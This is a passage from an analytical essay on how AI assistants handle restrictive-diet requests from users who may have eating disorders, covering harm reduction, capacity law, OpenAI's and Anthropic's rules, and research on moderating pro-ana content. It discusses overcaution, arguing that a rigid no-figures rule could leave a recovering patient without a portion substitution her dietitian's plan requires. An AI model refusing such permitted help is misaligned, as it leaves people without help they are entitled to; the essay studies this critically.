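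Some advocates want to use harm reduction more widely. Lucas, in *Rethinking Healing Through the Lens of Harm Reduction*, objects that treatment programmes and social media present freedom from every symptom as the only goal. In *Harm Reduction*, the Canadian eating disorder charity NEDIC notes that many people cannot get treatment, and that some use disordered eating to cope and have not yet found another way. In one of its examples, a person still goes for a run but plans to phone a friend afterwards and discuss the run with a support group that week.

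Clinicians seem to disagree about how common the approach is. Bianchi told Filter, a magazine about drug policy, that she had never met an eating disorder clinician who claimed to use it. But in Britain, many health service clinics name it as a guiding principle for patients who have been ill for a long time.

The evidence that it works is thin, and the 2024 review found no randomised trials. In one outreach programme, patients' symptoms fell and their body mass index rose by 1.24 points on average, but their quality of life, which was the main outcome, did not improve significantly. This result counts against an approach meant to improve patients' lives, though the study included only 15 people with anorexia and could easily have missed a benefit. Researchers also disagree about who counts as having long-standing anorexia. One proposed definition requires at least three years of illness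 and two failed treatments, while some participants in the studies had been ill for more than 40 years.

The most serious objection is to the comparison with drug use. Medical supervision can protect a person who uses opioids from infection and from doses of unknown strength, but a patient who agrees to stay underweight is still malnourished. She may keep losing bone, and patients who have seemed stable for years can decline suddenly and die.

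Starvation may also impair the judgement a patient needs to consent, so being underweight may be part of why she agrees to stay underweight. The review describes a study of 1,648 people in which underweight patients had a thinner cortex (the outer layer of the brain) and less brain volume than healthy people, and the differences were closely related to body mass index. Patients who had regained some weight had recovered only part of the loss. Researchers do not know how much these changes affect thinking. *First, do no harm*, a response to proposals for end-of-life care in anorexia, adds that a patient who knows the risks but doesn't feel that they apply to her may still seem able to consent.

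JD, who co-wrote the review, kept a very low weight for nearly a decade and describes considerable physical and social harm. Other people with experience of the illness worry that patients will hear an offer of harm reduction as permission to stay ill. It may also be too early to give up on recovery, since several studies found that standard treatments worked about as well for people who had been ill for many years as for others. The reviewers therefore accept harm reduction as a stage on the way to full weight restoration but not as the final goal. Trotter and Lucas, who support harm reduction, warn in *Harm Reduction Is Not an Excuse for Medical Neglect* that clinicians who adopt it without studying it may end up neglecting their patients.

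Defenders can reply that even when a patient's judgement is poor, accepting a low weight for now may be the safest option her doctor has if she would otherwise leave care altogether.

Harm reduction supports answers such as telling a user which symptoms mean she should go to hospital, without first making her promise to eat. It is a weaker argument for giving her a diet with enough protein and vitamins on the grounds that she will starve herself anyway. The diet would reduce harm only if it replaced something worse, and an assistant usually can't know whether it does. She may have had no workable plan until the assistant wrote one. Unlike an assistant, a doctor who agrees to a low target weight also examines the patient and can act when she gets worse.

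### Adult choice

Most people who ask about dieting do not have an eating disorder. If 1% of an assistant's users were ill and asked about dieting ten times as often as everyone else, about 91% of the questions would still come from people who are well. Adults fast for religious reasons, cut weight before a boxing match or diet foolishly out of vanity without having to prove that they are healthy.

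Supporters of refusal weigh a healthy adult's small loss against the harm to someone who is ill, but people who believe in a right to choose will object to that comparison. If adults have a right to take risks with their own bodies, a company can't override it just because other people would benefit.

Some of these objections came up in April 2026, when Anthropic told its assistant Claude to withhold precise diet and exercise guidance from users who show signs of disordered eating. Anthropic added this to Claude's system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) drew attention to the new paragraph, and a user called pretext posted the article on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers.

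One commenter called the paragraph "kind of crazy" and asked whether Anthropic would add another for every kind of bad behaviour. Another imagined Claude refusing to say how many calories are in pasta, and expected Anthropic to move the rule from the published prompt into the model's training, where users could no longer see it. A third compared the rule to the silly warnings printed on ladders, except that people can ignore a warning on a ladder. Several resented paying for the extra words in every conversation, including a programmer who thought the rule was irrelevant to work on his Pascal compiler.

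Others defended Anthropic. One replied the paragraph concerned people who actually had an eating disorder and shouldn't cause refusals for anyone else. When a critic complained that companies selling kitchen knives face no such demands, someone answered that knives don't give advice.

Hardly anyone in the discussion argued that an adult with anorexia has a right to a calorie target. Most critics worried about overreach, hidden rules or cost. The most useful question, from one commenter, was which signs Claude would rely on, since the instruction affects healthy dieters only if Claude mistakes them for ill. But even if Claude could always tell who was ill, that wouldn't settle whether to give the plan to an adult woman who says she has anorexia and still wants it.

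### Capacity and "pathological values"

Doctors and courts have dealt with a similar problem for decades, because some patients with anorexia refuse treatment that could save their lives. They ask whether the patient has decision-making capacity, the ability to make her own medical decisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity*, the law in many Western countries presumes adults have it. American clinicians usually look for whether a patient can understand the facts, appreciate that they apply to her, reason with them and express a choice. English law asks whether a person can understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, and communicate a decision.

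Both approaches assess how a person makes a decision, not whether the decision is wise. They also assess each decision separately, so a patient may be able to manage her money but not to decide about treatment.

Many patients with anorexia have capacity by these standards. *Eating disorders and palliative care specialists require definitional consensus and clinical guidance* cites a study by Elzakkers and colleagues of 70 women who had been ill for an average of 8.6 years. Clinicians judged that 46 had full capacity and 24 had diminished capacity. The MacCAT-T, a structured interview that covers the four abilities, gave a similar split of 43 to 25, though the two methods may not have picked out the same women.

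In 2006, Jacinta Tan, Tony Hope, Anne Stewart and Raymond Fitzpatrick argued that such tests miss how anorexia changes what patients value. They had interviewed ten patients aged 13 to 21 and eight sets of parents, and had given the patients the MacCAT-T. According to *Demian Whiting on pathological values* (2009), a philosophy blog post, the patients passed the standard tests. Yet other parts of life had come to matter less to them because of the illness, and some had made anorexia part of their identity. In the 2010 interviews, many of the 29 women also said that anorexia can make people less able to decide about treatment, partly by changing their values. A study of ten patients, several of them children, is enough to show that someone with such values can pass the tests, but not how often this happens.

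Tan and her co-authors called values that arise from a mental disorder "pathological values". Evans, in *Medical Paternalism, Anorexia Nervosa, and the Problem of Pathological Values*, gives two examples from the philosopher Jennifer Radden: that being thin matters more than anything, including staying alive, and that starving oneself is an achievement. Tan and her co-authors argued in 2006 that a value which clearly comes from a disorder is not authentically the patient's own, and that if it drives her refusal of treatment, clinicians have reason to doubt her competence to refuse.

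Critics fear that psychiatrists could use this idea to overrule anyone whose values they dislike. Evans notes that the label "pathological" comes from the profession whose power over patients is in dispute. She compares a patient with anorexia to a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion. Each may risk death for a conviction central to who they are that most people reject. Doctors generally respect the Witness's decision.

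The reasoning can also become circular. *A lived experience response to the proposed diagnosis of terminal anorexia nervosa* reports the complaint that some assessors infer incapacity from the anorexia itself. After watching an English court hearing about a patient called Pam, who had argued her own case eloquently, one observer asked whether any patient with anorexia could ever be found capable of deciding about treatment. The Open Justice Court of Protection Project's *Anorexia and the capacity to make decisions about nutritional intake* (2024) answers that the illness deeply affects thinking about food and weight but largely spares thinking about other subjects. That answer protects a patient's right to run the rest of her life, but it doesn't explain what she would have to show to be found capable of making decisions about food.

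Demian Whiting, a philosopher, thought that the 2006 interviews counted against the conclusion drawn from them. The patients understood the treatment, considered the risks of not eating and reached a decision, though they may have weighed those risks differently than they would have when well. Whiting also thought the appeal to authenticity begged the question. It discounts a value caused by an illness on the grounds that the value belongs to the illness and not to the patient, which is what has to be shown.

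Tan, Stewart and Hope (2009), in *Decision-Making as a Broader Concept*, replied that the tests are less settled than Whiting assumed. He had treated appreciation as part of understanding, but English law does not list appreciation, and the researchers who developed the idea thought it already covered pathological values. Tan and colleagues also pointed out that doctors might be justified in treating a patient against her will even if she had capacity. They said they wanted to describe the reasons for doing so without simply overriding patients for their own good.

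The blog post offers another reply. If hypnosis or a cult suddenly gave someone a few values that clashed with everything else she cared about, and no argument could shift them, it would be odd to say that she was now just reasoning differently. On this view, a value is suspect partly because it doesn't fit with the person's other commitments. A Jehovah's Witness's faith would usually pass this test because it fits into a whole way of life. Unfortunately, the values of a woman who has gradually rebuilt her life around being thin might pass for the same reason.

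Harcarik, Kim and Millum (2024), in *The ability to value*, want assessors to judge patients' ability to use their values rather than the values themselves. A person needs to have values, be able to call on them, reason from them to a decision and then act on it. They describe a girl in hospital who badly wanted to eat the melon her mother had brought, but her hands shook when she tried and she could not do it. The illness stopped her from carrying out a decision she had made, so a clinician can recognise the impairment without judging whether thinness is worth wanting. Harcarik and colleagues would find incapacity only if the impairment was substantial and came from some dysfunction of the mind or brain.

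English judges have reached similar conclusions by applying the requirement that a patient be able to "use or weigh" information. *Anorexia, Capacity, and Best Interests* discusses three cases in which the court found that the patient lacked capacity. In one, the judge called the patient's need to avoid gaining weight "the card that trumps all others".

Of these proposals, the ability to value best protects people with unpopular values. It also suits the many patients who are torn between wanting help and wanting to be left alone. But a patient who is not torn, who puts thinness first and acts on that, might still have capacity under this proposal, in which case her refusal of treatment would stand.

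### Forcing treatment and declining to help

All of these writers ask when doctors may treat someone who refuses. A user who wants a restrictive meal plan is in a different position, because she is asking for help and nobody is trying to treat her against her will.

Harcarik and colleagues describe autonomy as a claim against interference. If a woman has capacity, she can refuse a feeding tube, but that doesn't oblige a dietitian to write her a starvation diet. Evans similarly distinguishes between a clinician letting a Jehovah's Witness refuse blood and actively taking part in a treatment with goals that would harm the patient. So even if Whiting is right and the patient's choice is fully her own, it only follows that others must not override it, not that they must help her carry it out.

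A lack of capacity also doesn't automatically justify force. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that treatment may fail if a patient won't cooperate, and that forcing it on her may destroy trust she will need later. Declining to help requires much less justification than forced feeding or detention, and an assistant can decline to plan a user's starvation without first deciding whether she has capacity.

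The women whom Tan and colleagues interviewed in 2010 accepted far stronger measures than a refused request. All 29 thought that doctors should treat someone with anorexia against her will if her life was in danger, and many who had resisted treatment were later grateful for it. Most opposed legal compulsion when life was not at risk, because they thought recovery needed the patient's cooperation. The study recruited through treatment centres, so it missed anyone who had died or had left care for good, and the gratitude may be less common than it appears. Still, people who accept forced treatment in an emergency have little reason to think a declined diet plan is worse.

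The line between declining and coercing is not always clear. Only two of the 29 women had been under a formal treatment order, but 15 described losing their freedom of choice in some way, often because a clinician threatened them with compulsory admission. An assistant that agreed to keep talking only if the user saw a doctor would be applying a much weaker form of the same pressure. Secretly giving a user false calorie counts would be worse, since she would be acting on a plan she hadn't chosen. A user who is openly refused knows it and can look elsewhere, although she has fewer alternatives if every major assistant follows the same rule.

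An assistant can also decline too much. One of the women complained that whenever she turned down a food just because she didn't want it, everyone around her treated it as a symptom. An assistant that avoided discussing food with anyone who mentioned an eating disorder would make the same mistake.

The women who resented restrictions mostly resented feeling dismissed or belittled. Some who had no real choice about treatment did not feel coerced, because they trusted the people making the decisions and thought those people had listened to them.

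## The case for staying in the conversation and withholding the plan

Supporters of refusal want to keep a starvation diet away from someone who is ill, while many of their critics worry about what happens to her after an assistant turns her away. An assistant can take both worries seriously through redirection, which means declining the request but continuing to talk, either by responding to the distress behind it or by offering other help.

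The argument for redirection is that a person who makes an illness-driven request usually wants other things as well. She may ask for a plan of tiny meals and a way to hide it while also being frightened, lonely or tired of thinking about food. Some patients with anorexia want both to recover and to stay ill. Writing the plan helps her stay ill, and ending the conversation takes away a chance to talk about what else is troubling her. Redirection also suits an assistant that can't tell who is ill, because a healthy dieter who doesn't get the extreme plan can still get help with dinner.

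People who think an adult is entitled to the plan she asks for will object to this approach much as they would to a refusal, because she still doesn't get it. Supporters of full refusal can object that a long conversation gives an assistant more chances to give in, and may keep an ill person talking to a machine when she needs a doctor.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both adopted versions of redirection, but they disagree about what the assistant should offer in place of the plan.

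### OpenAI's rules

The Model Spec is a public document that describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. The October 2025 edition includes an example, "Eating disorder & dieting", in which a user who hates being fat asks how to starve without other people noticing (OpenAI, 2025). In the reply OpenAI approves, the assistant expresses sympathy, says that starving and hiding it is neither healthy nor sustainable, and offers to suggest "alternative ways to get to what you want".

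The example comes from a section on mental health, where OpenAI tells the assistant to help users feel heard, point them towards support, and "never change or quit the conversation". In a nearby example, a user says they might kill themselves, and OpenAI marks it as a violation for the assistant to say it is uncomfortable and suggest another subject. A model that follows the Spec can therefore decline to help someone starve, but it shouldn't close the topic.

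This is a default that users can explicitly override, as can developers, the companies that build products on OpenAI's models. The maker of a homework app, for instance, could tell the model to discuss only homework. OpenAI calls the rules that nobody can override "root" rules, and one of them forbids the assistant to encourage or enable self-harm. OpenAI's examples under that rule concern suicide, delusions and mania, and none concerns eating. It would help if OpenAI said whether a starvation diet counts as self-harm, since the answer determines how firmly the assistant must withhold one.

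Another root rule, on illicit behaviour, limits the questions an assistant may ask. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks for the volume of a spherical bomb but shows no sign of wanting to build one. The assistant should calculate the volume without asking whether the user plans to build the bomb, because OpenAI doesn't want assistants to decide whether to refuse by questioning people about their intent.

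Dieting isn't illicit, so this rule doesn't directly govern meal plans, but we have good reason to extend it to them. Suppose an assistant asked everyone who wanted a very restrictive diet whether they had an eating disorder, and wrote the diet for those who said no. People who hide their illness or don't know they are ill would get the diet, and only those who said they had an eating disorder would be refused. An assistant that redirects has already decided not to write the diet, so it can ask how someone is to find out what help she needs. She also has less reason to lie, because her answer won't get her the plan.

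OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully follow the Spec, so the document is better evidence of what the company intends than of what ChatGPT does.

### Anthropic's rule on figures

Anthropic has kept the instruction on disordered eating that it introduced with Claude Opus 4.7. The instruction appears in Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.8 system prompts* (2026), in the version dated 9 November 2026, and in *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), its Indonesian page for a newer model, which has the same date.

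Once a user shows signs of disordered eating, Claude should give "no specific numbers, targets, or step-by-step plans" about food or exercise for the rest of the conversation. The rule applies even when the figures would help someone set a healthier goal or understand a danger. Anthropic set this rule because it believes such details could trigger or encourage disordered eating, a worry that one of Winecoff and Klyman's interviewees shared.

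Under the prompts, Claude can also keep a conversational tone while declining part of a task, such as providing the figures, and it can tell the user openly that it is concerned. If she asks where to find support, it should direct her to the National Alliance for Eating Disorders helpline, because the National Eating Disorders Association's line no longer works. Under the Opus 5 prompt, a distressed person's wellbeing also comes before completing the task, since "a fluent and on-topic response can still cause harm".

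Anthropic is more cautious than OpenAI about prolonging the conversation. Claude should not press a user to stay once she is ready to leave. If it suspects a mental health crisis, it should state its concern and offer resources instead of asking questions to assess her safety. OpenAI's rule against quitting applies only to the assistant, so both companies could accept the user ending the conversation.

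OpenAI and Anthropic differ more over the user's goal. The user in OpenAI's example wants to be thinner, and if she has anorexia, that goal probably comes from the illness. An assistant that offers other ways to reach it is objecting only to her method. She could end up with an ordinary weight-loss plan, which may be dangerous for her even if it would be reasonable for someone else. OpenAI may have had a broader goal in mind, such as feeling better about her body, but the example ends before the assistant suggests anything. Anthropic's rule avoids the problem because Claude gives her no diet figures, whatever she says they are for.

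The sample reply also calls the user's negative feelings about her body "valid". Someone who has just said she hates how fat she is could take this as agreement. Anthropic's instruction to Claude is better here: avoid reflecting a person's feelings back in a way that amplifies them. Ignoring the feelings, though, would be worse than calling them valid.

Anthropic draws a similar line for illegal drugs. Under a paragraph added to the system prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, Claude should give information that could save a life, such as the signs of an overdose, but no doses or schedules (Willison, 2026, *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*). The eating rule covers only precise guidance on nutrition, diet and exercise, so Claude can still give similar warnings about dangerous symptoms, but the rule doesn't direct Claude to volunteer them.

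Nobody outside Anthropic can say exactly where the eating rule applies. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one version of each current prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use unpublished versions, and the prompt doesn't apply to products that other companies build on Claude. This matters because the prompt's safety instructions improved the model's handling of harmful requests when Anthropic tested Opus 5.

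Outsiders know still less about the instructions that other companies give their assistants. Willison wrote in April 2026 that Anthropic was the only major AI lab to publish the system prompts of its chat products. Outsiders therefore can't make a similar line-by-line comparison with Google's or Meta's prompts.

### A patient with a prescribed meal plan

Suppose a woman has recently left hospital after treatment for anorexia, and her dietitian has given her a meal plan with set portions. One evening the shop has run out of the yoghurt on the plan. She tells Claude about her illness and the plan, and asks how much of another food would make an equivalent portion, because she needs a figure in order to eat.

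Read literally, Anthropic's rule means Claude can't give her an amount. Claude would probably treat her history as a sign of disordered eating, the amount she wants is precise nutrition guidance, and the rule applies even if her goal is healthier. Claude could still suggest a similar food without an amount, encourage her to have the meal anyway, or help her write to the dietitian. But the dietitian may not answer before dinner. If Claude leaves the amount to her, she may choose it under the influence of the illness, and she will probably eat less than the plan requires.

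The same Anthropic prompts tell Claude to defer to the dose on the label when a doctor has prescribed a child's medicine. This is the right kind of exception, but the eating rule has no equivalent for a dietitian's plan.

The strict rule can reasonably be defended because Claude can't confirm that a dietitian wrote the plan, and a recovering patient may still fixate on any number she reads. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues), which describes the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have, says that clear rules make most sense when errors have severe consequences or when a model's judgement may not be robust enough. Both conditions could hold for a request like this one.

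But Askell and colleagues also warn that rules can lead to poor outcomes when a model follows them rigidly where they don't serve their goal, and that unhelpfulness is never "trivially safe". One of their examples is a rule to always recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional topic. A model that learned to do this even when it didn't help the person might come to put protecting itself ahead of the person's needs. Sending a patient back to her dietitian over a pot of yoghurt comes close to this kind of self-protection.

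Anthropic could probably solve most of the problem with a narrow exception that lets Claude help a patient eat what her plan already requires, while still declining to lower the total, set a target weight or write a new plan. The plan's total would then serve as a minimum. OpenAI uses related reasoning for some other sensitive material. It lets its models translate or reformat text that a user supplies, because the user already has it, provided that the model adds nothing harmful.

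The yoghurt question goes slightly further, because the size of the substitute portion is new information. Claude would also have to decline if the plan the user described contained dangerously little food. An exception would therefore require Claude to use some judgement, but much less than a general permission to discuss figures with people who are ill.

### Teenagers and their parents

A request to hide a diet from parents often comes from a teenager, and OpenAI has separate rules for users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI announced them in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (December 2025), after the American Psychological Association had reviewed a draft. OpenAI committed to putting teenagers' safety ahead of other goals, encouraging them to rely on people offline, treating them neither as small children nor as adults, and being clear about what they can expect. The rules call for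 extra care with disordered eating and with requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret, so a secret starvation diet falls under both. The assistant should offer something safer and encourage the teenager to talk to someone they trust.

Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, quoted in SQ Magazine, described the rest of the December revision as "a few smaller edits and simplifications", so the advice for adults probably changed little. The following March, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) still called the Spec the company's formal framework for model behaviour.

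OpenAI also plans to notify parents who link their account to a teenager's about conversations involving disordered eating, according to Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*. It already sends alerts about self-harm. An alert could get a teenager into care months earlier, because parents are the people most likely to seek treatment for her. But knowing about the alerts could also stop her from mentioning the problem at all, much as some patients hide symptoms from their doctors, and some parents will respond badly. At the least, an assistant shouldn't let her believe that a chat is private when it isn't.

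OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (March 2026) introduced six written policies for other companies, including one on "harmful body ideals and behaviors". A developer gives the policy to a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories), which checks whether a message falls under it. The developer can use the result to filter messages as they arrive or to review them later.

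Like a platform's moderator, a classifier of this kind can detect that a message is about extreme dieting, but it doesn't write the reply. If a developer only blocks the messages it detects, the user gets a full refusal. OpenAI calls the policies a starting point and advises developers to combine them with other safeguards, including thoughtful responses suited to the user's age.

Anthropic requires users of Claude's own app to be 18 or over because, it says, young people face a higher risk of harm from chatbots. According to its post about users' wellbeing, its software flags anyone who mentions being younger, and the company disables accounts it confirms belong to minors. But a 15-year-old who told Claude her age while describing her eating could lose access to the conversation in which she had finally told someone. Redirection is meant to avoid this, and Anthropic doesn't explain in the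 post what help she would receive when her account closes.

### One request, three replies

Suppose a user asks for a week of meals that provide far less food than a body needs, planned so that her parents won't notice. She gives no age, weight or diagnosis.

If the assistant complies, it writes the plan to fit her family's routine. A warning at the top would make this a partial refusal, but she would have the same plan. If she is ill, she has a schedule to follow and a way to keep her parents from finding out. But she might be well, an adult living at home who is tired of her parents' comments about her diet. The plan is still bad for her, but some people would say that this is her decision.

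In a full refusal, the assistant says it can't help, perhaps adds a helpline number, and supplies no plan. A company can check this reply easily because it contains nothing the user could misuse, and a user who is well loses very little. But a user who is ill may try a forum or another assistant. The assistant also hasn't asked why she wants to eat so little, which she may have been half hoping somebody would do.

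With redirection, the assistant says plainly that it won't plan so little food or help her hide it. It doesn't tell her she has an eating disorder, because it doesn't know. It might then ask what she is afraid would happen if her parents noticed. What it does next depends on her answer:

- If she says she has been fainting, it tells her to get medical care that day.
- If she says her father mocks her weight, it can help her decide what to say to him, or think of another adult she could talk to.
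- If she says she is perfectly well and only wants to look good at a wedding, it can talk about ordinary meals. Under Anthropic's rule it would probably still give no figures, since her first message already looks like a sign of disordered eating.
- If she asks for the plan again, it declines again without pretending to have misunderstood her.
- If she wants to stop, it lets her go.

Redirection is the hardest of the three to do well, because the assistant has to keep its position over many messages. In tests on suicide and self-harm that Anthropic reported in its post on wellbeing, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed a clear risk, but in only 86% of longer conversations. The two tests used different scenarios and the model is now old, so the gap is only a rough guide. Long replies are also a risk, because an assistant that explains at length why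 a diet is dangerous can end up describing the diet. Anthropic found that the newer Opus 5's replies in some harm-reduction contexts were longer and more detailed than they should have been.

The earlier formula, which weighed the chance of illness (*p*) and the harm of the plan (*H*) against a healthy person's loss (*C*), can be extended to cover this choice. Let *A* be the value to a healthy person of whatever the assistant offers instead, and let *B* be the good that further conversation does someone who is ill. *B* is negative if the conversation does more harm than good. Redirection is then better than full refusal when

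(1 − *p*) × *A* + *p* × *B* > 0.

*H* doesn't appear, because neither reply supplies the plan. So the danger of starvation diets, however great, is no reason to prefer full refusal to redirection, unless the assistant is likely to reveal parts of the diet during the conversation, a risk that would lower *B*.

Redirection is better than supplying the plan when *p* × (*H* + *B*) is greater than (1 − *p*) × (*C* − *A*). In the earlier illustration, where *H* was 50 times *C*, the threshold was about 2%. It falls to about 1% if the alternative makes up for half of a healthy person's loss (*A* = *C*/2) and further conversation neither helps nor harms an ill person (*B* = 0). An assistant with something useful to offer can withhold the plan on weaker evidence of illness, because healthy people lose less when it misjudges them.

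### Where the three views divide

People who agree on how much adult choice matters and how serious eating disorders are can still disagree about what an assistant should do, because they expect different consequences. Most of that disagreement is about four factual questions.

1. **Does blocking reduce the material, or only move it?** If an ill person quickly finds the same plan elsewhere, withholding it protects her less. The case for refusal then depends mainly on the company's wish not to take part. If even a short delay makes some people give up, withholding the plan does direct good.
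2. **Whom does blocking hurt?** Rules against pro-eating-disorder content can also catch people who are recovering and want to talk about it. The more often this happens, the stronger the case for answering, or at least for rules that target the limit and the secrecy and leave the subject of food open.
3. **Can an assistant recognise illness from a request?** If it can, it could help healthy adults freely and save its caution for people who are ill. If it can't, it has to respond to what the request contains, and some healthy people will go without things they could have used safely.
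4. **Does staying in the conversation help?** Redirection and full refusal both withhold the plan, so the choice between them rests largely on this. If people who keep talking are more likely to eat, tell someone or see a doctor, an assistant should stay. If they mostly keep negotiating for the plan, or talk to the assistant instead of seeking treatment, a brief refusal with a helpline number may be safer.

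## Does blocking reduce the material or move it?

Pro-ana communities have outlasted every ban so far. By 2005 they had large groups on MySpace, then the biggest social network in the United States. Boero and Pascoe spent more than a year studying the 14 largest public groups, which had 3,354 participants in total. According to NetFamilyNews, a site about young people's use of the internet, none of the 14 still exists. The groups broke MySpace's rules, and they closed, moved to other sites or went private under vaguer names. Ní Chéileachair notes that many users moved to Instagram after Tumblr and Pinterest banned thinspiration in 2012. In their review of research on TikTok, Griffiths and colleagues describe the same kinds of material moving there from Instagram and Facebook.

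This history shows only that some people carried on despite blocking. That isn't enough to show that blocking doesn't work, though people often conclude that it is. A block can fail to stop a woman who has been ill for years and still keep the material away from a girl who has never seen it. Whether the block does good overall depends on its effects on both. Researchers know much more about the people who carried on, because someone who never finds a pro-ana forum leaves no trace there.

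### How committed users respond

The hashtags that Instagram began blocking in 2012 are labels users add to posts so that others can find them by searching. A search for a blocked hashtag returns nothing, but users can still add it to their posts.

Chancellor, Pater and colleagues (2016), in *Thyghgapp*, carried out the first large quantitative study of how pro-eating-disorder communities responded to moderation. They collected 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 and looked for lexical variants of 17 hashtags that Instagram had moderated, some by blocking searches and others by showing a warning first. A lexical variant is a deliberate respelling that other members can recognise but that escapes a filter matching exact words. The 17 hashtags had about 40 variants each on average, nearly 700 in all, and one had 107. The respellings became more elaborate over time.

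Users largely stopped using the blocked hashtags but posted under variants of them. *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help*, a press release from Georgia Tech, the researchers' university, reports that likes and comments were 15% to 30% higher under the variants than under the originals. Posts with the variants also dealt more often with self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide.

According to the rest of the release's headline, banning words "makes it worse". Chancellor and colleagues drew no causal conclusion in the paper, and their data couldn't support one. Someone who learns a new spelling to keep finding thinspiration is probably more committed than someone who gives up when a search fails, and may have been more ill before the ban. If the casual users left and the committed ones stayed, the ban would have done some good. The average post would still attract more likes and the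 conversation would look darker, even if nobody who stayed had changed.

The study also had no control group. To measure the ban's effect, the researchers would have needed to check whether posts changed in the same way over the same years in a similar community that Instagram had left alone. Instagram was growing fast at the time, so later posts had more people to like them, and most of the variants presumably came later.

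Munmun De Choudhury, one of the researchers, suggested in the release that a ban might backfire by giving people more to look at. A search used to return only the word a person typed, but after the ban it could bring up dozens of unblocked variants. This is possible, but the effect would have to outweigh any loss of readers who gave up. Likes per post can also rise while total likes fall. If the number of posts fell by half and each one got 30% more likes, total likes would fall by 35%.

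Users can also leave hashtags out. Gerrard (2018), in *Beyond the hashtag*, wanted to study the posts that hashtag searches miss, so she opened new accounts and looked for pro-eating-disorder users in other ways. On Instagram she found 96 accounts through what their owners had written about themselves, and read 1,612 posts from the 74 that were public. Only 561 of those posts had a hashtag. On Tumblr she read 20 posts from each of 50 users, and 218 of the 1,000 had one. A filter that checked only hashtags would have missed 70% of the posts across the two sites.

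Gerrard thinks users probably avoid hashtags because they know that platforms police them. Her figures don't establish this, since she had no counts from before 2012 or from ordinary users to compare them with, and many ordinary users also post without hashtags. The profiles are better evidence, because they show that some users expected removal and had planned for it. Some said they had a spare account ready in case the platform closed the main one, and others said they weren't promoting anything, apparently to reassure a moderator.

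Together, the two studies show that committed users can get around a block on particular words with little trouble, so any researcher or company that measures success by counting blocked hashtags will overestimate it.

### Whether bans make communities more closed

A ban might do harm even if it didn't change the amount of material. In a 2012 blog post, *Banning pro-ana websites?*, Casilli warned of a "toothpaste tube effect", in which material that a company removes from one place reappears in another, and the people who post it end up in tighter groups that outsiders find harder to reach.

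He based this on a map of the French part of the web, described in *Online networks of eating-disorder websites* (Casilli, Pailler and Tubaro, 2013). Software that follows links from page to page found 559 sites in March 2010 and 593 in March 2012. Only 296 of the original sites remained, so about half had disappeared and new ones had replaced them.

The sites formed clusters, with many links inside each cluster and few between them. Those that survived had more links than the rest, and often connected sites within their own cluster that would otherwise have had no link to each other. By 2012 fewer sites joined one cluster to another, and the middle of the map was nearly empty. Casilli and colleagues point out that in 2010 a health charity could have approached the sites in the middle and hoped that they would pass its message outwards. Two years later it would have had to win over each cluster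 separately.

They observed this much, but they inferred that censorship was the cause and that bloggers were rearranging their links in anticipation of further restrictions. The timing makes this hard to check. Tumblr and Pinterest announced their bans in February and March 2012, so the second map came too early to show their effects. French politicians and web hosts had been pressuring pro-ana sites since about 2007, so the first map doesn't show the network before censorship either.

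Other causes could have produced the same pattern. Blogs on any subject come and go, and the ones with the most links probably last longest. Casual bloggers may have moved to Facebook during those two years, which would have thinned out the middle of the map, and the software tracked social networks poorly. Casilli and colleagues had no map of blogs on an uncontroversial subject for comparison. Casilli calls the counts "crude approximations", and a steady number of sites doesn't mean a steady number of people. He explains in the blog post that owners who feared a shutdown made two or three copies of their sites as backups.

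According to i3, Casilli's French research institute, he and Tubaro also fought the proposed ban on pro-ana sites until legislators removed it from the health law. This is a reason to separate what they observed from what they inferred, but it doesn't make their map wrong.

Lerman, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They compared three platforms with different policies. TikTok sends people who search for pro-anorexia terms to mental health resources. Reddit, which consists of separate forums run by volunteer moderators, banned its pro-eating-disorder forums in 2018. Twitter, now X, had rules against glorifying self-harm but enforced them loosely.

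The researchers collected 2.6 million tweets from 557,000 users, nearly 15,000 TikTok videos, and about 400,000 posts and comments from 46 Reddit forums on fitness, dieting, eating disorders and mental health. They used an algorithm to find groups of Twitter users who mostly reposted each other. Of the ten largest groups, four promoted eating disorders, including one that posted largely in Spanish and one in Portuguese. These four shared each other's posts but had little contact with anyone else. A fifth group also talked about eating disorders, mostly to criticise the other four.

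On Reddit, eating disorder forums had many links to forums about fitness, weight loss and mental health. On TikTok, eating disorder hashtags tended to appear alongside hashtags about recovery and body acceptance. Lerman and colleagues concluded that loose moderation lets closed and harmful communities form, and that effective moderation "significantly reduces" the problem.

Casilli and colleagues blame bans for isolating pro-ana communities, while Lerman and colleagues blame the absence of bans. Both might be partly right. People who want to stay ill may gather wherever they can, and a ban in one place may crowd them into another. Testing this would require following a community through a ban, which neither team did.

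Comparing platforms can't show whether blocking reduces the material or moves it. Suppose TikTok and Reddit drove away the people who wanted pro-ana content, and many of them went to Twitter. Even if the total hadn't changed, the two strict platforms would look healthier and Twitter would look worse, which is the pattern Lerman and colleagues found.

The way the researchers gathered posts may also have made TikTok look better than it is. They used the same search terms as on Twitter, but TikTok hides the results for some of them, and a keyword search misses videos whose text doesn't include the terms. They read the videos' descriptions but did not examine the videos. They measured isolation by reposts between people on Twitter and by mentions of one forum in another on Reddit, and had no equivalent measure for TikTok. A Reddit forum can look well connected because its members mention a weight-loss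 forum, which is not obviously a sign of health.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2024), another study of TikTok, also found mostly informative or encouraging videos in communities concerned with recovery, body positivity and healthy living. It suggests that TikTok's blocks may be part of the reason. Hashtags that users had altered to avoid moderation carried more negative content, as on Instagram. But Lerman and colleagues found that some misspelled hashtags led to videos about recovery, so some people who are getting better apparently also feel they have to hide from the filters.

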